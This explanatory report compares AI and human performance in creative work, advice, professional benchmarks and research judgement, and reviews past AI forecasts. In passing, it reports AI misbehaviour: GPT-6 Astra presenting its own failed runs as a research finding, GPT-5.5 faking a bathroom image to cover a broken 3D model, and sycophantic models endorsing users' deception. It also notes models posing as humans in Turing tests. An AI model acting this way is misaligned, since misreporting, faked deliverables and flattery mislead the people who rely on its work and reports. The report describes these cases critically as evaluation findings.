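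The publishing disputes of 2026 offer some indirect evidence about longer and more carefully selected work. In May, critics accused the eventual overall winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. *Granta*, the literary magazine that had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for asking. The accusation of misconduct did not stand. Desai and colleagues argue that within a few months, models could reliably detect AI writing in the way *Granta* had tried to.

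The publisher of a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, cancelled it over suspected AI use (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, *AI Fiction in the Wild*, 2026). Other authors have lost publishing deals or had books withdrawn after similar accusations, according to Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026).

These cases are poor evidence that AI can write a publishable novel, because an accusation does not establish how much of a book AI wrote, if any. They are better evidence that editors can no longer infer much about a manuscript's origin from its quality. In each case, professionals had chosen a text before anyone publicly questioned its origin, and they could not tell from close reading whether a person wrote it. Either AI writing had met a professional standard, perhaps after a good deal of human revision, or experienced readers had mistaken human writing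 for AI. The disputes also leave out the AI manuscripts that editors rejected, so they cannot show how often AI succeeds.

### Readers who order their own stories

Some readers now use chatbots to generate stories instead of waiting for them to be published. Gupta and colleagues examined more than 500,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from people who used it through a free website and agreed to share their chats with researchers. More than a third of the conversations involved fiction, much of it fan fiction or erotica, although a small number of very active users produced a large part of it. One user returned more than 30 times to a story about a news editor who travels back to 1994 to stop her parents' marriage, changing the school, the car or the magical scarf each time.

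Repeated requests like these could mean that the user was delighted with the stories or that none of them was right. Gupta and colleagues think it is often delight, because the user gets endless versions of a favourite story, each with a different ending. They also describe a fan-fiction reader who didn't want to wait two weeks for the next chapter of a story, and so fed each new instalment to ChatGPT and read its continuation. The story's writer was hurt when she found out. The reader had not judged ChatGPT's chapter to be as good as the writer's, and still wanted hers when it came. ChatGPT's chapter only had to be good enough to read that evening. That is a much lower standard than matching a human writer, and AI fiction already meets it for many people.

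## Pictures, music, humour and tests of original thinking

People can judge a picture, a joke or a clip of music in seconds rather than the hours a novel takes, so researchers can test these works on far more people. The results still depend heavily on who chose the works and who judged them.

### Pictures

The blogger Scott Alexander created the test of 50 pictures that Chen and colleagues analysed, and ran it in 2024. The pictures made by humans ranged from Renaissance paintings to digital art and included works by Paul Gauguin and Jean-Michel Basquiat.

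Style misled people, according to Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* Participants tended to label pictures in 19th-century styles as human and digital art as AI, although Alexander had warned them not to. They judged every Impressionist picture to be human except the Gauguin, the only one a human had painted.

The votes for favourite pictures show no clear preference for AI or human art. Alexander concluded that people slightly preferred AI art, because six of the ten pictures most often chosen as favourites were by AI, including the top two. But AI had made 26 of the 50 pictures, so chance alone would put about five in the top ten. When he left out the Impressionist pictures, human works took the top two places and six of the top ten. Among the 1,278 people who said they loathed AI art, the two favourite pictures were both by AI.

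Alexander also rejected AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands, and avoided the familiar look of the image generator DALL-E. He left out human works with text or tangled poses, which would have been too easy to identify as human. The test therefore compared the best AI pictures that hobbyists could offer with admired human ones, and provides little evidence about the average AI picture.

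Professional artists identified 66% of the pictures correctly, compared with about 60% for everyone who took the test, a difference of only three pictures in 50. Five people scored 49 out of 50. One digital artist said an AI picture of a ruined gateway was recognisable because its ornaments did not resemble anything and its worn paint did not suggest any original design. She said human artists leave a detail vague when they don't know what it should be.

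The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, relays another critic's reply that most AI pictures are kitsch and that people like kitsch. On this view, popularity is poor evidence of quality, which is also disputed in the fiction studies. Asking artists which pictures they preferred, without telling them who made each one, would be a better test of the critic's view. Alexander reported how well artists identified the pictures but not which ones they liked.

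### Music

The most widely quoted figure about AI music, that 97% of people cannot tell it from human music, comes from an October 2025 survey of 9,000 people in eight countries. The polling company Ipsos ran it for Deezer (2025), a streaming service that promotes its own tool for detecting AI music. Participants heard three clips, two by AI and one by people, and 97% "failed" to say which were which. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three were rock and that the human clip came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

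Deezer's announcement does not define failing. If participants had to classify all three clips correctly, most would have failed however the music sounded:

| Chance of classifying one clip correctly | Share who get at least one of three wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 87.5% |
| 60% | 78% |
| 80% | 49% |

The table assumes that a listener's three answers are independent. A 97% failure rate is worse than guessing, so something must have misled people. They may have assumed that most music is made by humans, or a 55-year-old recording may have sounded artificial. The result suggests that these AI clips could pass as human, but three clips of one genre cannot show how well AI music does in general. Deezer also did not report which clips people liked best.

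AI songs have also appeared in the charts. The German broadcaster DW reported that a song by a virtual artist reached number one on the country digital song chart in November 2025. Another virtual artist, Xania Monet, had gospel and R&B hits and signed a $3 million record deal. The Velvet Sundown attracted a million monthly listeners on Spotify before revealing that it was a "synthetic music project".

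Chart success shows that some people will choose an AI song at least once. It is weak evidence of quality, because marketing and novelty also sell songs. Two thirds of the streaming users in Deezer's survey said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity. Few people still buy downloads, so a small number of buyers can put a song at the top of a digital sales chart. A chart position also doesn't show how much of the song a person wrote.

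The hits come from a huge number of attempts. Deezer was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. Such tracks made up 34% of new uploads but only about 0.5% of listening, and up to 70% of that listening was faked to collect royalties. If the true share was 70%, genuine listening to AI tracks was about 0.15% of the total. These figures understate the tracks' appeal, because Deezer does not recommend AI music and new songs compete with decades of older ones. But a few hits among millions of tracks do not show that AI matches professional musicians song for song.

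### Humour

Many tests of AI humour use the *New Yorker*'s caption contest, in which readers suggest captions for a cartoon. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) asks models to explain why a caption is funny, and another model checks whether the explanation mentions the crucial element. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026) asks models to pick the caption that belongs to a cartoon, or to pick which of two captions people found funnier.

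These tests have answer keys, so researchers can score them automatically. They measure whether a model understands jokes and can predict people's taste in them, not whether it can write a good one.

In *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026), twelve people rated AI-written cartoon captions from 1 (not funny) to 5 (very funny). The best method averaged 3.51 on one collection of cartoons and 3.38 on another, between "moderately funny" and "funny". The next best averages were 3.11 and 2.47, so how a model is set up to write jokes makes a considerable difference. But the study compared AI methods only with one another, so its ratings do not show whether the captions were as funny as ones written by people.

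In *How funny is ChatGPT?* (2024), the psychologists Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz compared ChatGPT 3.5's answers to comic prompts with ordinary people's answers to the same prompts. They also had the model write satirical headlines in the style of *The Onion*. Raters who did not know the source found the model's jokes at least as funny as the ordinary people's, and its headlines about as funny as *The Onion*'s own.

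Professional comedy writers write *The Onion*'s headlines, so AI has matched professionals, as judged by a lay audience, in at least one narrow form of comedy. Headlines are short and formulaic, with many published examples to learn from. A stand-up comedian also has to sustain an hour of material and respond to the audience, which neither captions nor headlines test.

### Naming unrelated words

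Psychologists also measure creativity with short tests, many of which measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different responses to an open question. *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity* (Olson, Nahas and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Divergent Association Task, in which people name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. The task takes about a minute and a half and needs no human judges.

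A program called GloVe, trained on the text of billions of web pages, represents each word as a list of 300 numbers. These numbers work like the coordinates of an arrow, and words that appear in similar contexts have arrows pointing in similar directions. The distance between two words is

distance = 100 × (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between their arrows. The distance is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 100 if they are at right angles. The score is the average distance over all 21 pairs of the first seven valid words.

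For example, "arm" and "hand" are 39 apart, and a list of seven body parts scores about 50. "Prickle" and "tickets" are 114 apart, and a list of those two words plus "hippo", "jumper", "machinery", "tomato" and "violin" scores 95. Most people score between 65 and 90, and the average is about 78.

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse et al., 2026) compared models released up to June 2025 with 100,000 people. Several models, including GPT-4, scored higher than the average person, but none matched the average of the top half of the people, let alone the top tenth.

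"The top half" is a harder standard than it sounds, because these people qualified by scoring well on the same test. If scores follow a bell curve, the top half's average is higher than about 79% of individual scores. A model could therefore beat three quarters of people and still score below that average. When set to choose words more randomly, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores.

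More recent experiments have passed this standard, even with small models. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of six openly available models with those of 9,297 people. They strengthened connections within each model that mattered more for prompts such as "Surprise me" than for prompts such as "Be precise". The table compares the models' average percentiles with those of the best human groups, again assuming a bell curve.

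| Group | Percentile of its average score |
|---|---|
| Top half of people | 79th |
| Small models with better prompts | 88th |
| Top quarter of people | 90th |
| Small models with strengthened connections | 94th |
| Top tenth of people | 96th |

The researchers chose the settings that worked best on the test, which somewhat inflates the models' scores, and the human participants were not the 100,000 people in the earlier study. Still, the finding that the top half of people outscore every model no longer holds, though the top tenth may still be ahead.

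In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased. Their fitted curve turns down above roughly 100 billion connections, but a curve of that type has to turn somewhere, and the researchers had to guess the sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

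### How well the test predicts creative work

A program can score highly without anything most people would call originality. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, wrote a simple algorithm that picks words by their distances from one another. It scored 94.1, compared with averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, measured distance with a program other than GloVe and found that nouns drawn at random from a dictionary scored at least as well as every family of models they tested.

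The test is more meaningful for people, who cannot calculate these distances, but it is still a weak guide to what they achieve. Olson and colleagues found that its scores correlate at about 0.3 to 0.5 with scores on the Alternative Uses Task, in which people think of new uses for objects such as a paper clip. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues cite research in which scores on that task correlate at only about 0.2 with the creative achievements people report, which means they account for about 4% of the differences in reported achievement.

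The same paper found that the word test predicted language models' performance on creative-writing benchmarks better than the other tests it examined. But it did not predict whether a model would give varied answers when asked the same thing repeatedly. GPT-5.4 had the highest score of any model, yet it put "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. GPT-4-turbo used "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists, while the most common word among the 100,000 people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs.

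Models with nearly equal scores can also differ in ability. In the *CreativityNeuro* experiments, a second method of adjusting the models raised their word scores almost exactly as much as the first. 720 people then rated the models' answers to other tasks, such as inventing a game-show challenge. The first method made the answers more original and surprising, but the second did not reliably improve them. However, the first method also made the suggested uses for objects less useful, with one model proposing to hollow out a book and turn it into a giant marimba.

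How AI compares with people also depends on how the people are tested. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* repeated an earlier study in which chatbots had done well on the Alternative Uses Task. AI still scored higher on average, but when people had better instructions and more suitable time limits, AI's best answers were no longer significantly better than theirs.

### Which people AI has matched, and before whom

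| Form | Human side | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | well-known painters and digital artists | about 11,000 volunteers | no clear preference |
| Music | one rock band | 9,000 survey participants | most could not identify the AI clips; no preference reported |
| Jokes | ordinary people | lay raters | AI at least as funny |
| Satirical headlines | professional comedy writers | lay raters | about equal |
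| Unrelated words | the general public | a formula | AI above average, and in some tests above the top half |

The evidence that AI matches professionals is strongest for pictures and headlines, where lay judges liked its work about as much as that of skilled people. Both tests used short or hand-picked work, and neither reported which work experts preferred. The music survey shows only that listeners had trouble identifying AI music. The word test has the clearest scores but is the least like creative work, because it produces only a list of unrelated nouns.

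## Advice, professional work and research judgement

Bad advice or a decision to fund the wrong research may do harm for years, while a dull picture only wastes a moment of the viewer's time. People may dislike advice or a research judgement when they first see it, or they may like it and find out later that it was wrong. Most tests of AI detect only the first kind of failure.

### Moral advice and emotional support

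People rated AI's advice highly almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues had ChatGPT answer 195 medical questions that doctors had already answered on a public internet forum. Health professionals who did not know the source preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of 585 judgements. They rated 45% of its replies empathetic or very empathetic, compared with under 5% of the doctors'. But the doctors were volunteers writing to strangers, and their replies averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for ChatGPT's. A doctor who was paid and had the patient in the room might have done much better.

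In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral dilemmas in *The New York Times*. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. In another 2025 study, by Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues, people judged AI's replies to accounts of personal experiences more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders.

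Telling people that a reply came from AI makes it less comforting. Ovsyannikova's readers still preferred the AI replies when they knew the source, but they were reading about other people's troubles. In a 2024 study by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, people described a situation of their own and received a reply. AI's replies made them feel more heard than other participants' replies did, but they felt less heard when they believed AI had written the reply. Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 people in which AI wrote every reply and only the label differed. People found the replies labelled as human more empathetic and supportive, especially when the replies expressed shared feeling and care.

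Ratings are also a poor guide to whether advice is good. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, flattering replies about a conflict made participants more certain they were right and less willing to make peace, yet participants rated those replies as better. An AI adviser could therefore win a blind comparison by giving worse advice. A better test would be to follow up months later or ask the other person in the conflict.

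### Sympathy and the law

Flattery is less of a problem in judging, because a judge has to disappoint somebody in every case. Researchers have instead asked whether AI weighs sympathetic facts as human judges do. In an earlier study, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave American federal judges a mock appeal in a war-crimes case. They varied whether precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant was a sympathetic figure. Sympathy affected the judges' decisions, while precedent had little detectable effect.

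In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o. Unlike the judges, it followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting it to decide more like a human judge, but none worked. In a 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, they used a dispute about which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time, whereas federal judges had done so about half the time.

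The judges in the war-crimes experiment discussed precedent and policy in their written reasons and did not mention the defendant's character. This may explain part of the difference, because a model trained on published opinions is trained on the reasons judges give, which leave out some of what influences them.

GPT-4o judged these cases better than the professionals did if a judge's job is to treat like cases alike, but it missed a reason for leniency that experienced judges noticed if the job includes mercy towards a sympathetic defendant. The experiments used only a few dozen judges and one dispute each, so they cannot show how AI would handle a court's ordinary work.

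### Professional work, one document at a time

GDPval, the blind test of professional work by Patwardhan and colleagues, covers 1,320 tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Each task takes a professional about seven hours on average. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which experts prefer the AI's work or call it a tie.

That score rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study of September 2025, won or tied 47.6% of the time. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. Counting ties as successes raises the models' scores, but experts still preferred the human's work to GPT-5.5's only about 15% of the time.

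### Whole projects

Results on the Remote Labor Index are much less favourable to AI. The index consists of 240 freelance projects from Upwork in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, jewellery design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026). The AI gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver everything the client ordered. Human evaluators compare the result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

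When the test appeared in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in 2026, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. American export controls interrupted the evaluation of Fable 5, so its first published score, 16.1%, covered only 218 projects. The model would have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the remaining projects.

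Better models account for only part of the increase. The Center for AI Safety also gave the newer models professional software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual amount, because it costs more to run.

Even so, agents improved faster than some of the people running the test expected. In June 2026, when the record was 4.17%, Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, which helped build the index, said she did not expect agents to improve quickly, according to *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026) in the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. Within a month, the record was almost four times higher.

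### Work that an organisation would use

FrontierCode 2.0, a test by the coding company Cognition, measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept AI-written changes. An automatic test can show that code runs, but maintainers also care whether it is readable and fits the rest of the project. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

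The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, including planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even when given many examples of Epoch's graphics, while a human designer made a simple one.

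GPT-6 Astra made a worse mistake in a pilot experiment. It capped answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A polished report of the experiment might well have pleased a reader who did not check the setup.

Epoch's standard is within reach for some tasks. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. But Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that in a later round, none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees.

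### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | What the AI produces | What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | one piece of work, with full context | an expert prefers it or calls a tie | GPT-5.5: 84.9% |
| Remote Labor Index | a whole freelance project | a client would accept it | GPT-5.5: 6.3%; Fable 5: 15.8% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | a change to a software project | a maintainer would merge it | Fable 5.2: 49.1% |
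| Epoch's staff tasks | everyday research and design work | share of criteria met | Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra: 65% |

Much of the gap between the first two tests comes from the kind of work involved, not from newer models, since GPT-5.5 took both. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which models can make by writing text or code. Many Remote Labor Index projects require operating design or video software and looking closely at the result. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room, but the 3D model it delivered was misshapen.

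A project with more parts also gives an AI more chances to fail. Suppose a project has ten parts and an AI does each one acceptably 85% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, all ten parts will be acceptable about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). This fits Sehwag's account of the failures. She said agents could do parts of a project but had trouble understanding the brief, finishing every part and combining the parts into a coherent whole.

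The Center for AI Safety found that models succeeded no less often on projects that had taken people a long time than on shorter ones. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a short piece of music. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick likewise considers Fable 5.2 as good as human experts at much computer work, but well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

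The people who build a test decide how hard it is. The best model scored only 12% on the test in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), which covers specialised fields such as chip design and trading. Its makers chose fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, and they criticise GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy. Readers can therefore infer little from a score of 12% or 85% about how much human work AI can do unless they know which tasks the makers left out.

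Grading by AI would make such tests cheaper and easier to repeat, but it can badly distort the results. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, for which it was accurate on average. When the judge graded newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human graders did. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. A judge could catch the faked bathroom picture only by opening the 3D file and inspecting it, and current AI agents are poor at using the software this requires.

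### Research ideas before and after the experiment

In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in language technology. Some wrote research ideas, and others reviewed those ideas alongside a language model's without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel, with an average score of 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84 for the human ideas.

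A follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), tested whether the ideas worked. In it, 43 experts each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper on it. When other experts reviewed the papers blind, scores for the AI ideas had fallen more than scores for the human ones on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness. The AI ideas lost their earlier lead, and on some measures the human ideas scored higher. The model was weak by 2026 standards, but the drop also shows that expert reviewers can overrate untested proposals.

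More recent models still have trouble with the details. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers researchers in those areas published in 2026. The agents were better at finding the directions researchers took than at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts who compared the proposals and papers blind saw the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success.

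Matching what other researchers do is a questionable measure of taste, because a brilliant idea that nobody else had would count against the AI. *IdeaTaste* partly answers this objection, since the experts gave their lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. The comparison still favours people, because their ideas had lasted long enough to become papers, while nobody had tried the AI's ideas and discarded the failures.

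### Choosing between proposals

A researcher also has to judge other people's ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could do this for research on AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

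At first the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimated that another researcher would agree 77% of the time on the remaining 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%.

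Even this gap applies only to choices that a confident expert found clear. On ordinary pairs, the experts agreed so rarely before discussion that a model's agreement with them would be very weak evidence of good taste.

Some of the models' errors came from giving the original question too much weight. Both the models and the experts had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered it. Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs.

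Newer models have not closed the gap. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other new models scored close to chance.

### What 92 pairs can show

With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, because the pairs reuse the same 50 proposals. The test therefore cannot show whether one model is a slightly better judge than another, or whether judgement got worse between August and November.

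Fable 5's lead could even be luck. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if the models' preferences were arbitrary and independent of each other, the best would have about an even chance of reaching 60%. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when the model spent more effort on reasoning, which suggests some skill. It rose by the same amount when the model scored proposals one at a time.

A model that truly agreed with the experts 77% of the time would almost never score near 50% on 92 pairs, so the models in Wang's rerun did not match these experts under these conditions. All ten researchers came from two organisations, so a different panel might have given different verdicts.

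### Research with a measurable result

AI does much better when it can test its ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to fix ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and unsupported claims. For each fault, five agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. A separate program scored each attempt and rejected any that damaged the model's general abilities. The agents shared their results and could keep trying for 48 hours.

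For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on each of the seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea. Giving them a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

The comparison was uneven, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge. The human researchers could not see how their ideas performed and revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also overstates how good the winning method is. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through random error, the highest score would typically be more than two and a half standard deviations above the method's true quality. The agents' best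 methods did pass a further, unseen test, but that test compared them with the untrained model, not with the human ideas.

The agents could try a mediocre idea, see a low score and move on, at a cost of about $4 an hour, so they did not need to know in advance which idea was best. A researcher choosing a year-long project cannot do that and has to rely on taste. People had also made the choices that the scores could not test, such as which faults to study and how to measure them. Anthropic cautions that such evaluations are only proxies for how a model would misbehave in the real world.

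### Whether taste is a separate ability

Some critics think taste is a different kind of ability from problem-solving. Mastroianni, for example, separates subjective from objective intelligence. The *TASTE* results give this view some support, since Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models at completing long tasks but scored near chance on choosing between proposals. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly finds GPT-6.2 Astra extremely good at hard problems but bad at working out what a user wants, which he describes as high intelligence with little wisdom.

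The opposing view is that taste is knowledge of patterns, which people acquire by seeing many attempts succeed or fail. On this view, models lack taste because they have had less practice at choosing than at solving. The disagreements among Baig and colleagues' experts suggest that much of research taste is knowledge of this kind. The table groups the causes of disagreement that Baig and colleagues found in recordings of the experts' discussions.

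| Why the researchers disagreed | Share |
|---|---|
| someone misread the proposal, or its text was confusing | 23% |
| they expected different results, such as how widely a technique would work | 23% |
| they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently | 21% |
| someone did not know about earlier research | 9% |
| it was unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |
| other reasons | 19% |

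Careful reading, knowledge of earlier work and accurate predictions would settle more than half of these disagreements, and a model could in principle learn all three. Only about a fifth came from different priorities. These findings cover only disagreements, and the judgements all the experts shared may depend on something else.

Training experiments also favour the second view. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) collected points in long tasks where an AI agent had to choose between two directions, and used the eventual outcome to label the better choice. A model trained to make these choices chose better on tasks it had not seen, so at least this kind of taste can be learned. When the model advised another agent, that agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%.

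That experiment had a recorded outcome to learn from, but research often has none for years, and citations are one substitute. *TastyBench* (2025) asked models to predict which papers would gain citations faster. The models did badly, but the paper's authors suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research. Papers can attract citations because their topic is fashionable or their authors are famous, so a model could learn to predict citations without learning to recognise a good idea.

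Models can also learn the wrong patterns from expert judgements. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' preferences, some models noted which techniques a particular researcher liked and looked for those. The layout of a test can also reveal the right answer. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that the position of the better of two items had a 91.6% skew towards one side. Before they shuffled the positions, a model could have scored very well by always picking that side.

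Prediction cannot settle every choice. Two researchers may agree that one project has a 5% chance of a major discovery and another has a 90% chance of a modest improvement, and still disagree about which to fund. A model could learn either researcher's preference from enough examples, but the projects' outcomes would not show whose preference to copy.

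## Earlier predictions of human-level performance and how they turned out

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, published several predictions for the next ten years, including that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also expected a computer to become world chess champion and to discover and prove an important new theorem.

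None of this had happened by 1968. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after the deadline. The music prediction is harder to date, because Simon and Newell did not say which critics, or how many, had to approve. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard a piece by Bach and two imitations, one by a music professor and one by a program that David Cope had written. The audience took the program's piece for Bach's and the professor's for the computer's. If fooling listeners is enough, the prediction came true about 30 years late. But the listeners were recognising a style, not judging the music's value, and critics have never agreed on when computer music became good.

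### Turing's five-minute conversation

In 1950, Turing proposed what people now call the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a program, then decides which is the person. He expected that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes, meaning the program would fool people at least 30% of the time. He was more cautious on BBC radio in 1952, when he said it would take at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred.

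By 2000, home computers had more storage than Turing thought necessary (a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes), but no program had passed his test. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a program posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had fooled a third of the judges. Critics objected that the character excused the program's clumsy English and ignorance.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a more careful version with 126 students and 158 paid online participants. Interrogators had five minutes to chat with a person and a program side by side. Some models received only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a persona, an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The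 table shows how often interrogators took the program for the human.

| Program | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

Both models with a persona easily passed Turing's 30% threshold, so his prediction came true about 25 years late. But the threshold is low, since ELIZA came within three points of it among the online participants. GPT-4.5 with a persona met a much harder standard, because interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual human.

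Turing also underestimated how much storage would be needed, at least for the method that eventually worked. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion connection strengths, which at the usual 16 bits each take up about 6,500 times the storage he expected.

GPT-4.5 could pass for a person in a short, casual chat, but this does not show that it could do most subjective tasks well, such as giving advice or writing a story. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They identified the program most accurately when they said something bizarre or told it to ignore its instructions, but few tried this.

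### Ninety-five forecasts of human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined a large collection of predictions, because a few famous ones could be unrepresentative. Researchers had searched the literature for predictions about AI since 1950 and found 257, of which 95 gave a date for AI as capable as people. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year to which the forecaster assigned a 50% chance.

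Experts had made 62 of the predictions and non-experts 33. The experts often disagreed with one another by fifty years. Among the experts, 34% expected human-level AI in 16 to 25 years, as did 39% of the non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise in AI did not help people predict when it would reach human level. They thought this unsurprising, because people learn to predict well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI gets such feedback.

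They also tested a popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The joke seems unfair, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The study could not measure accuracy directly because human-level AI did not exist in 2012. Every prediction whose date had passed was wrong, and the rest were untested. But the experts disagreed so widely that most of their predictions had to be far off.

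Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress that needs only steady work, which people can schedule fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis. Because the problem was so old, they thought it was probably not close to being solved. Alpöge and Claude proved it 14 years later. The ten-year claim is easier to assess if matching humans needs only more of the current kind of training than if it needs the breakthrough that Mastroianni thinks is missing.

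### Surveys of AI researchers

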